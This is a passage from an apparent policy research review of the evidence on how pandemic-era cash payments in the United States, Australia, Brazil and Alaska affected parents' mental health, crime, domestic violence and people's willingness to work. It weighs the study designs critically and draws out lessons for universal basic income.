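Higher-income parents also received the credit, so the triple difference measures how much more it helped poor parents than richer ones. The estimate may also be too low because Batra and colleagues assumed that everyone who looked eligible had received the money, when only 65 per cent of those people reported receiving it. Some of the rest may not have noticed the deposits.

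The larger worry is that the credit may have changed which parents responded to the survey, which would distort the result. Pignatti and Parolin (2023), in *The Effects of an Unconditional Cash Transfer on Mental Health*, note that the survey's response rate was generally below 10 per cent.

Kovski and colleagues, in *Unconditional cash transfers and mental health symptoms among parents with low incomes* (2023), studied about 15,000 parents who managed their food benefits through a mobile app, 95 per cent of them women. They found some reduction in anxiety and depression, but not in every version of their statistical model. Anxiety fell only after three months of payments.

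Glasner and colleagues found no effect in the Understanding America Study, a national panel whose members are paid to answer surveys online. Collyer and colleagues also found none in two surveys of New Yorkers.

In their published paper, *The effects of an unconditional cash transfer on parents' mental health*, Pignatti and Parolin (2024) show how much the results depend on the comparison group. They used a government telephone survey that reached 438,693 adults in 2021, with a response rate of 44 per cent. Respondents reported on how many of the past 30 days their mental health had not been good.

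A comparison of parents with childless adults showed no effect from the credit. But parents of children under five reported about 15 per cent fewer bad days than parents of older children. Both groups of parents received the credit, but most families got $50 a month more for a young child than for an older one.

| Study | People surveyed | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues | Adults in an online Census survey | Low-income parents with childless adults, then with the same gap at higher incomes | Less anxiety and depression |
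| Kovski and colleagues | Low-income parents using a food-benefit app | Parents due larger and smaller increases | Small improvements in some models |
| Glasner and colleagues | Paid online panel | Parents with childless adults | No effect |
| Pignatti and Parolin, main design | Adults in a telephone survey | Parents of younger and older children | Fewer bad days |
| Pignatti and Parolin, alternative design | Adults in the same telephone survey | Parents with childless adults | No effect |

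Pignatti and Parolin think the comparison with childless adults hides a benefit. Parents' mental health tends to worsen in the autumn, when school starts, and in both 2019 and 2020 it worsened more sharply than other adults' did. The credit's monthly payments ran through the autumn of 2021, when most children still could not get a vaccine, so a seasonal decline could have offset a benefit from the payments. When the researchers used 2019 data to adjust for the season, the estimates suggested an improvement but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

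Most estimates from the study's preferred comparison are only marginally significant. Among families with one child, where the child's age group is certain, the simple before-and-after estimate is small and not significant.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Pignatti and Parolin estimate that the benefit of $50 a month is about a quarter the size of the average harm of losing a job. If the effect grew in proportion to the money, the full $300 a month for a young child would do more good than losing a job does harm. A benefit that big would probably show up in a comparison with childless adults, whatever the season. It seems more likely that the estimate is too high than that the first few dollars matter most.

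The mental health of parents with young children began to improve in March 2021, when Congress passed the credit expansion, four months before the first payment. This early improvement was almost as large as the later one, which appeared after the third payment and vanished when the payments stopped. Pignatti and Parolin suggest that parents felt better because they knew help was coming. They found no such pattern among families whose credit did not change, which counts against the possibility that life was getting easier for parents of small children that spring for some unrelated reason.

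The IRP's *Effects of Unconditional Child Tax Credit Transfers on Parents’ Mental Health* (2025), a summary from a poverty research institute at the University of Wisconsin, reports that mental health in this study improved among women but not men, and that the effects were stronger for single parents and for households with incomes under $35,000. This agrees with the Census survey result and suggests that the dispute is partly about which parents to look at, because a payment that helps a minority of poor parents can easily have no visible effect on parents as a whole.

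Gennetian and Gassman-Pines (2024), in *The Effects of the 2021 Child Tax Credit on Parents’ Psychological Well-Being*, reviewed the research and called the evidence "thin, narrow, and mixed". They found no sign that the credit made parents feel worse. An opinion article in The Hill, based on its authors' own analysis, concludes more bluntly that the credit reduced hardship without improving parents' psychological wellbeing, though it says families did worry less about money in some cases.

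A later study with a weaker design, *Expanded Child Tax Credit, Family Health, and Material Hardships* (Ettinger de Cuba, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 5,813 people caring for young children three times between 2018 and 2022. Those who received the monthly payments had lower odds of anxiety than non-recipients. But nearly all families qualified, so those who missed out were unusual, and whatever kept them from getting the money, such as not having filed a tax return, may also have affected their mental health.

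Findings are more consistent on alcohol and drug use, which sceptics of cash payments often raise as a concern. *Advanced Child Tax Credit Monthly Payments and Substance Use Among US Parents* (Donahoe, Brown-Podgorski and colleagues, 2025) compared parents with childless adults in a sample of 41,853. Parents used less tobacco during the payments, and their use of alcohol, cannabis and illicit drugs did not change significantly. Pignatti and Parolin also found no increase in smoking or drinking.

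*The 2021 Child Tax Credit and Children's Health and Well-Being* (Wang, Collin and colleagues, 2026) found that children's behavioural health improved during the monthly payments. The improvement did not last once the payments ended, even though families received the other half of the credit as a lump sum the following spring. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Child behavioral health improved with expanded child tax credit*, behavioural problems then increased, most of all among Black and lower-income children, whose families had gained the most from the expansion.

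The researchers suggest in the study's policy points that the payments caused stress and hardship because they were temporary. That is plausible, but the payments stopped in the winter when the Omicron variant was spreading, so comparing one period with another can't easily separate the effect of losing the payments from the effect of Omicron.

### Randomised trials

Random assignment avoids the argument over comparison groups. If a lottery decides who gets the money, school closures and fear of infection should affect winners and losers alike.

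The American trials of one-off payments during the pandemic found no benefit. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American research on cash transfers and young people's mental health, covers these trials. Jacob, Pilkauskas and colleagues found no effect on symptoms of depression and anxiety. Jaroszewicz and colleagues found no effect on a broader measure of psychological wellbeing that also included happiness and control over one's life.

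These results are evidence against the idea that any cash payment will improve wellbeing. They are weaker evidence that cash doesn't matter, because government support also expanded for the control groups in 2020 and 2021, and most households received stimulus checks whether or not they had been picked for a trial. The trials therefore measured the effect of one more payment on people who had recently received others.

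Regular payments did no better in Baby's First Years, an American trial that gives low-income mothers monthly cash from soon after a child's birth. When the infants were one year old, mothers receiving the larger payments reported similar levels of distress and hope to those receiving the smaller payments.

Cash transfers have a better record in poorer countries. *Annual Research Review* cites a meta-analysis by McGuire and colleagues, which pooled 45 studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America covering 116,999 people. Cash transfers raised subjective wellbeing by 0.13 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. A gain of 0.13 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

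Cash transfers do not always improve mental health. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* describes a programme in Ecuador that gave families monthly payments worth about 10 per cent of their household income. Young children in the poorest families developed better, but their mothers' mental health did not improve and may have worsened.

### Why the results differ

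McGuire and colleagues found that the effect on wellbeing grew with the size of the transfer relative to family income. The Coronavirus Supplement added 97 per cent to a single person's basic unemployment payment at its full rate, 44 per cent after the first cut and 27 per cent after the second. Financial stress was no longer lower at the 27 per cent rate.

For many American families the child credit was a much smaller change. Pignatti and Parolin give the example of a household with two young children and an income of $55,000, whose annual credit rose from $4,000 to $7,200, an increase worth about 6 per cent of its income. A parent with two young children and no earnings went from no credit to $600 a month, and the evidence of a benefit is strongest among the poorest parents.

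The size of a payment doesn't fully explain its effect on wellbeing, however. Australians who withdrew their retirement savings early took out A$8,223 on average, and e61 found little effect on most people's wellbeing or financial stress. Someone who received the Coronavirus Supplement for its full duration got about A$8,600. The supplement was paid fortnightly, while people usually took out their savings in one or two withdrawals, so the contrast might suggest that regular payments work better.

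But the two groups also differed in how much they needed the money. People who withdrew their savings left themselves with less for retirement, while the supplement cost its recipients nothing. Akyol suggests that some people spent their withdrawals on non-essentials or put them into other investments.

Evidence from the child credit points the same way but is inconclusive. Two studies found an improvement only after about three monthly payments, possibly because people need to see money arrive a few times before they relax. Batra and colleagues looked for such a build-up and found no clear trend. Baby's First Years also paid monthly and found no effect on mothers, which suggests that regularity alone is not enough.

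Relief from job-search duties is the hardest explanation to rule out for Australia. It would account for the contrast with the United States, where the child credit did not release anyone from job-search appointments. It also fits the finding that long-term recipients gained most, since they had been under the duties longest, but the extra money also mattered most to them. According to Scimex, Klein and her co-authors think that both low payments and the duties were doing harm. Their surveys cannot separate the effect of higher payments from the effect of relief from the duties.

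The best reason to think that money mattered comes from Botha and his co-authors, who found that the supplement was linked to lower distress through reduced worry about bills. If recipients had felt better mainly because they didn't have to apply for jobs, their distress should have fallen even when their worries about bills did not.

Experiments from outside the pandemic offer another partial test. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty‐related outcomes in high‐income countries* (Rizvi, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten experiments conducted between 1968 and 2020, all with regular payments and no requirement to look for work. Life satisfaction tended to rise when the payments were more generous than existing benefits, but not when they were similar. Dropping the conditions therefore seems to have done little for life satisfaction unless people also received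 more money.

In two of the trials, people who got the payments had mental distress 0.25 standard deviations lower, a larger effect than most pandemic studies found. The reviewers rate their certainty in that figure as low, and only a few trials measured either outcome.

A more direct test would compare Australians who had job-search duties before the pandemic with supplement recipients who had never had them, such as full-time students. If both groups improved by the same amount, the money would be the likely cause. If the students improved much less, relief from the duties would probably explain much of the other group's gain, although students may also have needed the money less.

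## Crime and violence

Extra money can push crime up or down. People who can afford food and rent have less reason to steal, and couples who worry less about bills may be less likely to become violent. But people can also spend the money on alcohol and drugs, and carrying cash makes them targets for robbers. When benefits go only to people out of work, recipients also have more free time, which some spend shut in with a violent partner. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020), which examines a yearly payment to everyone in Alaska, cites earlier studies in which theft fell after some welfare payments and deaths from substance abuse rose after others. Total crime can therefore stay level while particular offences rise or fall sharply.

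### Lockdown and the fall in crime

Lockdown explains the timing of the fall in crime across much of Australia better than the government's record payouts do. Payne, Morgan and Piquero (2021), in *Exploring regional variability in the short-term impact of COVID-19 on property crime*, used six years of Queensland police records to forecast property crime for March to June 2020, then compared the forecasts with what police recorded. In April, residential burglary was 50 per cent below forecast, shop theft 49 per cent, robbery 41 per cent and car theft 38 per cent. The Coronavirus Supplement did not begin until 27 April. Shop theft was already below forecast in March, and it began rising again after April, as the supplement reached people's accounts.

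Payne and colleagues think thieves had fewer opportunities. Visits to shops and places of recreation fell by an average of 37 per cent in April, and people spent 15 per cent more time at home, where they could watch their own and their neighbours' property. Burglary of business premises was 23 per cent above forecast in March, when owners were starting to leave them empty, and fell later. Cash payments can't easily explain why burglars would switch from houses to businesses.

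In *Changes in Crime Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Meyer and Lewis (2021) found that robbery and larceny (theft without force or a break-in) fell in 29 large American cities during all or part of the period from March to December 2020. Homicide and car theft rose, and burglary did not change significantly. The rise in car theft is evidence against the idea that government money removed the need to steal. Meyer and Lewis suspect that opportunities for crime changed, and they advise against basing policy on pandemic crime trends until researchers understand their causes.

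Western Australia's crime figures make it tempting to attribute changes in crime to income support. *Crime decrease during COVID*, a local news article published by Your Local Examiner in April 2021, compares the state's monthly offences with the changes in support. Police recorded 23,469 offences in March 2020, 17,619 in April and a low of 15,788 in August. Offences then rose from September, when the government first cut the supplement, until December. Matt Keogh, a federal opposition MP, said crime had spiked again after the supplement ended in March 2021, and that this was "no coincidence".

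The timing is weaker evidence for an effect of the supplement than it seems. About three-quarters of the fall between March and August had happened by April, before the supplement could have had much effect. The first cut took effect on 25 September, so it explains little of that month's rise. Property crime in Australia also tends to fall in autumn and winter, as Payne and colleagues note, so some increase from September was likely anyway. The August low is harder to attribute to lockdown, because Western Australia had lifted most of its restrictions by the end of June, and money may have played some part in it. Comparing districts where many people received the supplement with districts where few did would be a much better test. The spike that Keogh described could not be checked against official figures, because those for early 2021 had not yet come out.

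### Estimates of what the money did to theft

The best evidence that emergency income support reduced theft comes from the United States. Henke and Hsu (2022), in *CARES and crime*, estimate that higher unemployment benefits cut crime by 20 per cent, mainly through a 24 per cent fall in property crime. CARES is the March 2020 law that created the $600 supplement. Henke and Hsu used difference-in-differences and event studies, which trace an outcome period by period before and after a change. They also controlled for unemployment, other policies of the time and how much people stayed at home, measured with mobile-phone tracking data.

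Those controls make the estimate far more credible than a raw trend. But every state paid the same $600 in the same months, so no state without it could serve as a comparison. Researchers have to compare places by how much the money added to local benefits, or by how many people received it. Mississippi, where $600 was a very large increase, differs from Massachusetts in many ways that could have affected crime that spring. Phone data show whether people left home, but not whether shops were open or police were patrolling as usual.

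*The Effect of the CARES Act on Property Crime* (Cassino, 2025) also found lower burglary and larceny rates under the law, using simpler regressions that controlled for lockdown. This adds little to Henke and Hsu's result. The law took effect as the lockdowns began, and it combined benefits, stimulus checks and help for businesses, so a link between crime and the whole law doesn't show the effect of the payments to individuals.

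The 2021 Child Tax Credit arrived after the strictest lockdowns, and the evidence on it is less favourable. In an unpublished paper, *Evaluating the Impact of an Income Shock on Crime*, Peng compared American counties that gained different amounts from the credit because their household incomes and numbers of eligible children differed. For each additional $1,000 that eligible families received, a county had 15 more arrests per 100,000 residents. Arrests for violent offences did not change and arrests for property offences fell slightly, so the increase must have come from other offences, which include drug crimes.

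Peng's study measures arrests, which depend on police activity as well as on crime. Police work was returning to normal in 2021 and 2022, possibly at a different pace in counties with many poor children. That difference could explain a rise this small.

Brazil's grant was much larger, but *O pagamento do auxílio emergencial durante a pandemia de COVID-19* (Vilar, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Brasília, found no statistically significant effect on theft in national data for 2020 and 2021. The thesis begins with a man whom police caught trying to steal from a public building in São Paulo in April 2020. He told them he was hungry and wanted to go to jail so that he could eat. Federal forensic examiners in the city noticed that they were attending fewer thefts once the grant had started, and Vilar used the national data to test this impression.

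The test was weak. Vilar could not get usable theft records from the states, so the data cover only cases handled by the federal police, such as thefts from federal buildings. The case numbers are small, and the statistical model has problems, as Vilar acknowledges. Vilar could therefore easily have missed an effect on ordinary street theft.

Henke and Hsu's result and Peng's could both be right. The $600 supplement went to people who had just lost their pay, whereas many families who received the child credit had lost no income. Replacing a lost income may prevent thefts that a top-up to a steady income does not. If so, payments to workers displaced by AI would prevent more crime per dollar than a UBI that also goes to people with secure jobs. But the evidence for this is one careful estimate from the spring and summer of 2020, when lockdown was changing crime everywhere.

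### Violence at home

Lockdown removed many chances to steal, but it kept violent people at home with their partners. Calls to police about domestic violence in 14 American cities rose by 9.7 per cent in March and April 2020, according to a study by Emily Leslie and Riley Wilson summarised in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Research in Brief Domestic Violence Calls for Service*. Much of the rise came from households with no recent history of such calls. It began before states ordered people to stay at home, and so before the first stimulus checks went out in April. A simple comparison of calls before and after the checks would therefore make the money appear to have caused an increase that had already begun.

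Calls are also an uncertain measure of violence. In the working paper *Effects of COVID-19 Shutdowns on Domestic Violence in US Cities*, Miller, Segal and Spencer found the same early rise in calls to 18 police departments but no increase in the domestic assaults that police recorded as crimes. Neighbours at home all day may have heard more arguments and called the police more often. Tani found that recorded domestic assaults in New South Wales and Victoria fell during the 2020 lockdowns, though by less than other assaults did.

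Henke and Hsu also studied partner violence. Howard University's *Drs. Hsu and Henke's Research to be Published* reports that the $600 supplement led to a 9 per cent rise in reported partner violence against women. The same payment may have reduced theft while increasing violence at home, perhaps because recipients spent more time there or drank more. But having her own money can also make it easier for a woman to report her partner and leave him, so reports could rise even if violence did not.

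The University of Warwick's *Unemployment substantially increases domestic violence, new study finds* describes research by Sonia Bhalotra and others, which found that men who lose their jobs are more likely to commit domestic violence and women who lose theirs are more likely to suffer it. More of the supplement went to places where more people had lost work. Unless a study completely separates the supplement from job loss, its estimate of the supplement's effect will include some of the harm that job loss did.

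The Brazilian evidence on killings is more favourable to cash. *Public policies and femicides during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Diaz, Pereda and colleagues, 2025) combines daily records of femicides in São Paulo from 2016 to 2020 with monthly figures on jobs and emergency aid and an index of how much people were isolating. A femicide is the killing of a woman because she is a woman, often by a partner. The paper's fixed-effects models compare each place with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between rich and poor areas.

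The probability of a femicide more than doubled during the strict isolation of March and April 2020. The increase was larger in poorer municipalities, where men's job losses drove it. The emergency grant reached 29.8 per cent of the population in those areas, and Diaz and colleagues estimate that its protective effect was more than twice as large as the harm from the job losses.

Femicides are rare, so a few deaths can change an estimate like this substantially. The grant also began in April and continued as isolation eased, so it is hard to be sure that the money, rather than the easing, reduced the risk. The surge itself may not have been typical of the region. *Against All Odds, Femicide Did Not Increase During the First Year* (Aebi, Molnar and Baquerizas, 2021) found that the number of femicides in Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay and Spain in 2020 was similar to that in each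 of the three previous years, with no peak in the strictest months. Still, the São Paulo study directly tested whether emergency cash offset the violence that followed job loss, and found that it did. Bhalotra and her co-authors also tested whether unemployment benefits soften the effect of job loss, and the University of Warwick says more cautiously that benefits could reduce the violence if governments design them correctly.

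### Alaska's dividend and the timing of payments

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, from the returns on a state investment fund built from oil revenue. Adults and children get the same amount whatever their income, and people expect it to continue. Watson and colleagues call it the closest programme to a UBI anywhere, but it is too small to live on. In the years they studied, it averaged about $1,600 a person, less than a tenth of a typical income for a family of four.

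Researchers used Anchorage police reports from 2000 to 2016 to compare the period after each Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend (PFD) payment with ordinary days. Substance-abuse incidents rose by 14 per cent the day after the payment and by 10 per cent over the following four weeks. The Anchorage Daily News' *New research shows some kinds of crime rise after Alaska PFDs* (2019) gives drink-driving and disorderly conduct as examples. Property crime fell by 8 per cent, and violent crime did not change.

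These effects nearly disappear over a whole year. *PFD study shows little impact on crime* (2019), published by ISER, the University of Alaska institute where the researchers worked, estimates that substance-abuse incidents rise by 1.05 per cent and property crime falls by 0.61 per cent over the year. It values the net effect at less than 2 per cent of the 2016 dividend.

The annual property crime figure is almost exactly an 8 per cent fall lasting four weeks, averaged over 52. It therefore leaves out any effect the dividend has during the rest of the year. The study could not detect such an effect, because everybody in Anchorage gets the money every year and the study compares weeks just after payday with weeks long after it. Watson and colleagues measured the effect of a payment arriving, which is different from the effect of residents being permanently a little richer.

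Comparisons of larger payments with smaller ones come closer to that. *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Child Welfare System Involvement* (2025), a study of cash for families with newborns in Flint, Michigan, cites research using year-to-year changes in Alaska's dividend. In that research, an additional $1,000 reduced substantiated allegations of child maltreatment by 15 per cent by age three. The Flint results also suggest that cash prevents maltreatment.

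The earned income tax credit, a lasting annual payment to low earners, also seems to have protected women from violence. *Intimate Partner Violence and Income* compares mothers with childless women before and after Congress expanded the credit in 1993. Physical and sexual assaults on mothers fell, most of all among unmarried mothers. The credit requires earnings, so having a job may have helped some of these women as much as the money did.

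Advocates of a UBI can fairly say that universal cash has not caused a crime wave in Anchorage, and that lasting income support may reduce violence within families. The evidence from Alaska and the pandemic does not show that a UBI would noticeably cut crime in general. The Anchorage evidence is also of limited reassurance, because a UBI large enough to live on would be many times the size of Alaska's dividend, and ISER reports that larger dividends brought more substance-abuse incidents.

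Smaller, more frequent payments might avoid part of that problem. *Crime and the EITC* (2024), a working paper, found much the same pattern as in Alaska after payments of the earned income tax credit, which most families receive at about the same time of year. Within three weeks of the peak in payments, drug crime rose somewhat, while burglary and robbery fell substantially. The researchers used a 2017 change in the law that shifted the payment dates to confirm that the payments, not the season, caused these changes.

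In Alaska, substance-abuse incidents rose more in years with a larger dividend, but property crime did not fall more. ISER therefore suggests spreading the money over the year. Twelve payments of $133 would leave people with less to spend on a binge than one of $1,600, and each might still prevent a few thefts. This is a guess, because the payments in the study were all far larger than $133. The weekly American supplement and the fortnightly Australian one were already paid in installments, whereas the stimulus checks were closer to Alaska's lump sum.

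Frequent payments also have to arrive on time. *Minor delays in regular paychecks elevate the risk of intimate partner violence* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which even short delays to regular pay increased women's risk of this violence, possibly because of the strain of stretching the last of the money. Backlogs at American benefit offices in 2020 caused much longer delays.

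## Whether recipients worked less

People lose unemployment benefits when they take a job, but parents kept the 2021 Child Tax Credit whether or not they worked. A UBI would resemble the credit in this respect, but most of the debate about whether pandemic money kept people from working, and the most detailed evidence, concern unemployment benefits.

### The American supplements

The bank records that Ganong and colleagues used to study spending also show when people went from benefits back to wages, and whether they returned to their old employer (a recall) or started work for a new one. The researchers concentrated on new jobs because recipients had to accept any suitable offer, so those whose old employer wanted them back had little choice.

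Before the pandemic, about 5 per cent of recipients started a new job each week. This rate fell by four percentage points in the spring of 2020, starting a month before the first $600 payments. *Micro and Macro Disincentive Effects of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2021), by Ganong, Greig and colleagues, draws on data from 800,000 recipients in ten large states. It reports that the rate rose by half, from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent, when the supplement expired at the end of July. The rate was still less than half its pre-pandemic level.

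In the August 2023 revision of their main paper, they compare the two weeks before the supplement ended with the four weeks after, and estimate that job-finding rose by 0.76 points. When the $300 supplement began in January 2021, job-finding fell by 0.59 points. They repeated the calculation at 30 dates when benefits had not changed and found no change as large as either. Something other than the money could still explain the result, but it would have had to raise job-finding in August and lower it in January, in the same weeks that benefits changed.

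Their second method relies on the flat $600 having raised some people's benefits proportionally more than others'. When it ended, a worker with a regular benefit of $300 a week dropped from $900 to $300, and one with a regular benefit of $600 dropped from $1,200 to $600. As a share of the average of the old and new amounts, the first worker lost 100 per cent and the second 67 per cent. Each additional 10 percentage points of loss went with an additional rise of 0.16 percentage points in the weekly job-finding rate. The first worker's chance of starting a new job in a given week should therefore have risen by about half a percentage point more than the second's. Scaled up to the whole supplement, this relationship implies that the $600 had been lowering the weekly job-finding rate by about 1.4 percentage points.

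That is nearly twice the first estimate, perhaps because the second method compares workers looking for jobs in the same labour market. If one delays taking a job, another may take it, so the difference in hiring between them can be large while total hiring hardly changes. Economists call the effect of raising one person's benefit the micro effect, and the effect of raising everyone's the macro effect. The before-and-after comparison comes closer to measuring the macro effect, although it misses any slower response by employers, such as creating fewer vacancies.

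Economists compare results across studies using the duration elasticity, the percentage by which the average spell of unemployment lengthens when benefits rise by 1 per cent. The median estimate in pre-pandemic research is 0.5, which means that a 10 per cent rise in benefits would lengthen a 20-week spell by one week. Ganong and colleagues estimate 0.06 to 0.11 for the $600 supplement, so the same rise would add only about one to two days. For the $300 supplement, they estimate 0.10 to 0.22. Their model implies that the $600 supplement lowered employment by an average of 0.6 per cent while it lasted, about a twentieth of the jobs shortfall at the time.

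The first published estimates were lower. *Spending and Job Search Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, a February 2021 draft by Ganong, Greig and colleagues, gave an elasticity of 0.02 or less and a fall in employment of 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. Every recipient had been eligible for the supplement, so the researchers had no group without it for comparison. They relied on a model of job search, and set its search costs to match how quickly people who were not recalled to their old jobs left benefits. That pace had been similar with and without the supplement, so the model implied that the supplement had little effect. Later drafts estimated the effect from the weekly change in job-finding when the supplement ended, and by comparing workers who lost more of their benefit with those who lost less. The resulting elasticity is still small, but it is at least three times the figure in the February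 draft.

### Why the American response was small

Most earlier studies were of longer-lasting benefit changes in normal labour markets. In their calculations, Ganong and colleagues replaced normal conditions with those of 2020, one at a time, to see how the elasticity changed.

| Conditions | Duration elasticity |
|---|---|
| Lasting increase in a normal labour market | 0.5 |
| The increase lasts only four months | About 0.4 |
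| New jobs and recalls are also harder to come by | About 0.25 |
| Recalls also make up more of the returns to work | 0.18 |
| Job search also responds less to benefits each week | 0.07 |

A four-month supplement can't affect the rest of a long spell of unemployment, and discouraging people from looking for work makes even less difference when few would have found it in those four months anyway. The supplement's short duration and the shortage of jobs together explain about half of the gap between 0.5 and 0.07, and both could recur in an ordinary recession. Neither would lower the figure for a permanent increase, because a shortage of jobs matters in this calculation only when the increase ends before many people would have found work.

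Recalls normally account for about 20 per cent of exits from unemployment benefits, but they accounted for 75 per cent in May 2020 and still close to half in October. Ganong and colleagues assume that benefits don't affect recalls. They found a possible small effect when the $600 supplement ended, but even the largest plausible effect would not change their conclusion about total employment.

The last step in the table is the least certain. Ganong and colleagues think that looking for work was a greater burden in the pandemic, because interviews were hard to arrange and jobs meant wearing masks, dealing with difficult customers and risking infection. They inferred this burden from the weak response to the money and did not observe it directly. When they checked whether older workers or parents had responded differently, as one might expect if health or child care was the obstacle, they found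 no clear pattern.

Some economists had reached a similar conclusion within weeks of the supplement's end. The San Francisco Fed's *Did the $600 Unemployment Supplement Discourage Work?* (2020) argued that a lasting job was worth more to most people than the remaining extra benefits, and found little or no effect on job search in recent labour market data. Arindrajit Dube compared states after the $600 ended. According to GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, states with low regular benefits, where the incentive to return to work had strengthened most, did not gain more employment than states with high ones, and if anything gained slightly less. States also differed in their outbreaks and restrictions that autumn, so this comparison could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the bank data.

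None of this evidence covers people who quit their jobs to claim benefits. The bank data include only people who were already unemployed, and American workers who quit without good cause usually aren't eligible.

### Australians and New Zealanders

New Zealanders living in Australia could work there and faced the same labour market and pandemic as Australian jobseekers, but only Australians could receive unemployment payments. The e61 Institute's *Higher benefits increase job-seekers' time out of work* (2025) compares the two groups before and after the Coronavirus Supplement. The share of unemployed New Zealanders finding a job each week fell from 10 to 8.6 per cent, while the share among similar Australians fell from 8.7 to 5.3 per cent.

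Subtracting one fall from the other gives 2.0 points. The institute's own estimate is lower, at 1.7 points, perhaps because it adjusts for differences between the groups. That is 19 per cent of the rate at which Australians had been finding work. The underlying research note, *Do higher unemployment benefits reduce incentives to work?*, also reports that job separations, which include quits and layoffs, rose by 64 per cent among people eligible for the supplement. Employers may find it easier to let people go when benefits are generous.

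This is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the government also relaxed job-search duties for Australians at about the same time as it introduced the supplement. New Zealanders without benefits had no such duties to begin with. The Australian Treasury's *Income Support for Individuals* (2020) describes the government gradually bringing the duties back as it cut the supplement to A$250 that September. Some of the 19 per cent therefore probably comes from recipients no longer having to apply for jobs, so the estimate probably overstates the effect of the cash.

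Two other things may have widened the gap between the groups. New Zealanders who could find neither work nor benefits had a strong reason to go home, and if many did, those who stayed would have been the ones with better prospects. New Zealanders may also have taken jobs that Australians did not pursue, which would widen the gap without reducing the number of people in work.

The figure for separations is less reliable. Job losses in March 2020 were concentrated in some industries, so even a modest difference in the industries Australians and New Zealanders worked in could have produced a large difference in how many lost their jobs. The e61 Institute thinks the rise in separations is probably unique to the pandemic, when the payment was very large and many people had health reasons to stay away from work.

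One argument for generous benefits is that they give people time to find a job that suits them, which should lead to higher pay later. The research note found no evidence of this in the years that followed. But there were few good jobs to wait for in 2020, so the result is weak evidence about whether a more generous benefit would help people find better work in a stronger economy.

Matt Nolan, a research manager at e61, said the findings did not make the supplement bad policy, since the government had designed it to support households and limit the spread of disease. He also said that people working less does not necessarily weaken the case for higher benefits in general, because benefits prevent poverty as well as insuring people against job loss.

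### Why earlier Australian figures showed no effect

Five years earlier, economists had found no such effect in national figures. Borland (2020), in *New finding*, compared the share of unemployed people moving into work each month with the same months of 2017 to 2019. That share collapsed in April 2020, then returned to its usual level while the benefit was still nearly double its pre-pandemic amount. Borland also reasoned that if recipients were turning down work, employers would take longer to fill jobs and vacancies would increase. The vacancy rate partly recovered after its initial fall but never rose above its earlier level.

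Pro Bono Australia reported that Borland and Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, took the same evidence to a Senate inquiry. According to Shteyman's *Lifting unemployment benefit found to slow job hunting*, Scott Morrison, then prime minister, was relying on anecdotes from businesses that could not find staff. The national figures were a reasonable answer to those anecdotes because they ruled out a wholesale refusal to work.

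The national figures could not rule out an effect of the size that e61 found. The economy was reopening in mid-2020, and employers were taking back many of the people they had just laid off. Without the supplement, the share of unemployed people moving into work might have risen well above normal, so its return to normal could conceal an effect. The figures also include unemployed people who were not receiving benefits, which dilutes any change among those who were. The supplement could also have made vacancies harder to fill while the recession reduced the number that employers advertised.

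Both results could also be right. Suppose 100 people are competing for 10 jobs and half of them search less because their benefit has gone up. The other half will get more of the jobs, so a comparison between the two halves will show a large effect, but employers will still fill all 10. The national figures would then look normal, as Borland found. E61's study measures something close to the micro effect, while Borland's figures reflect the macro effect along with everything else that happened in 2020.

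They disagree less over policy than the headlines suggest. Borland defended a permanent rise of A$125 a week, from A$282.85 to A$407.85, and pointed out that the benefit would still be below the pay of 99 out of 100 full-time jobs. Bradbury and Whiteford (2020), in *Unemployment support will be slashed by $300 this week*, wanted the benefit to be at least half the minimum wage, as it had been in the 1990s, and thought the gap between the benefit and the minimum wage was wide enough to avoid discouraging work. On e61's estimates, Borland's 44 per cent increase would lower job-finding by about 9 per cent. Nolan's remarks imply that someone who cares about poverty could accept a reduction of that size.

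Borland adds that money can help people find work by paying for transport and interview clothes and easing their worries. Klein and her co-authors heard something similar from their respondents. The e61 comparison measures the net effect, so the discouraging effects outweighed any such help.

### A rule for small increases

e61 uses these results to estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a 10 per cent increase in benefits (around A$80 a fortnight at recent rates) would lower job-finding by 2.1 per cent and keep the average recipient out of work for about one more week. e61 appears to assume that each 1 per cent increase in benefits has the same effect, since dividing the 19 per cent fall in job-finding by the benefit increase of about 90 per cent gives 0.21 per cent for each 1 per cent.

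Suppose a recipient has a steady 2 per cent chance of finding work each week, so that she would be unemployed for 50 weeks on average. If a 10 per cent rise in her benefit lowers that chance by 2.1 per cent of its level, to 1.96 per cent, her expected spell becomes 51 weeks. For someone with the 8.7 per cent weekly chance that e61 measured among unemployed Australians before the supplement, the expected spell is only eleven and a half weeks, and the same increase adds less than two days. An extra week is therefore a fair estimate for people likely to be out of work for about a year, but too long for those who find jobs quickly.

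The rule covers only people who are already unemployed. The example of a full-time worker on the minimum wage, which was about A$750 for a 38-hour week in 2020, shows why the rule fails for large increases. The table uses Borland's figure for the basic benefit and ignores tax.

| Weekly benefit | Increase | Fall in job-finding under the rule | What the job adds to income, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
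| A$283 | None | None | A$12.30 |
| A$311 | 10% | 2.1% | A$11.55 |
| A$354 | 25% | 5.3% | A$10.40 |
| A$558 | 97%, with the full supplement | About 20% | A$5.05 |

Workers have to pay for fares and child care, and in 2020 they also risked infection. A worker who values these burdens at A$6 an hour is better off keeping the job in the first three rows and leaving it in the last. The burdens differ between workers, so as the benefit approaches the wage, more of them are better off leaving. The e61 research note therefore predicts no rise in quits if the benefit increases by 10 or 25 per cent, but predicts that people will leave their jobs if it gets close to their wage.

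This problem arises because people lose the benefit when they take a job. If the A$558 were a UBI, the minimum-wage worker would keep it and earn the full A$19.70 an hour before tax on top of it. People could still work less because of the extra income or the taxes that funded the payment, but however large it was, they would not have to choose between it and a wage.

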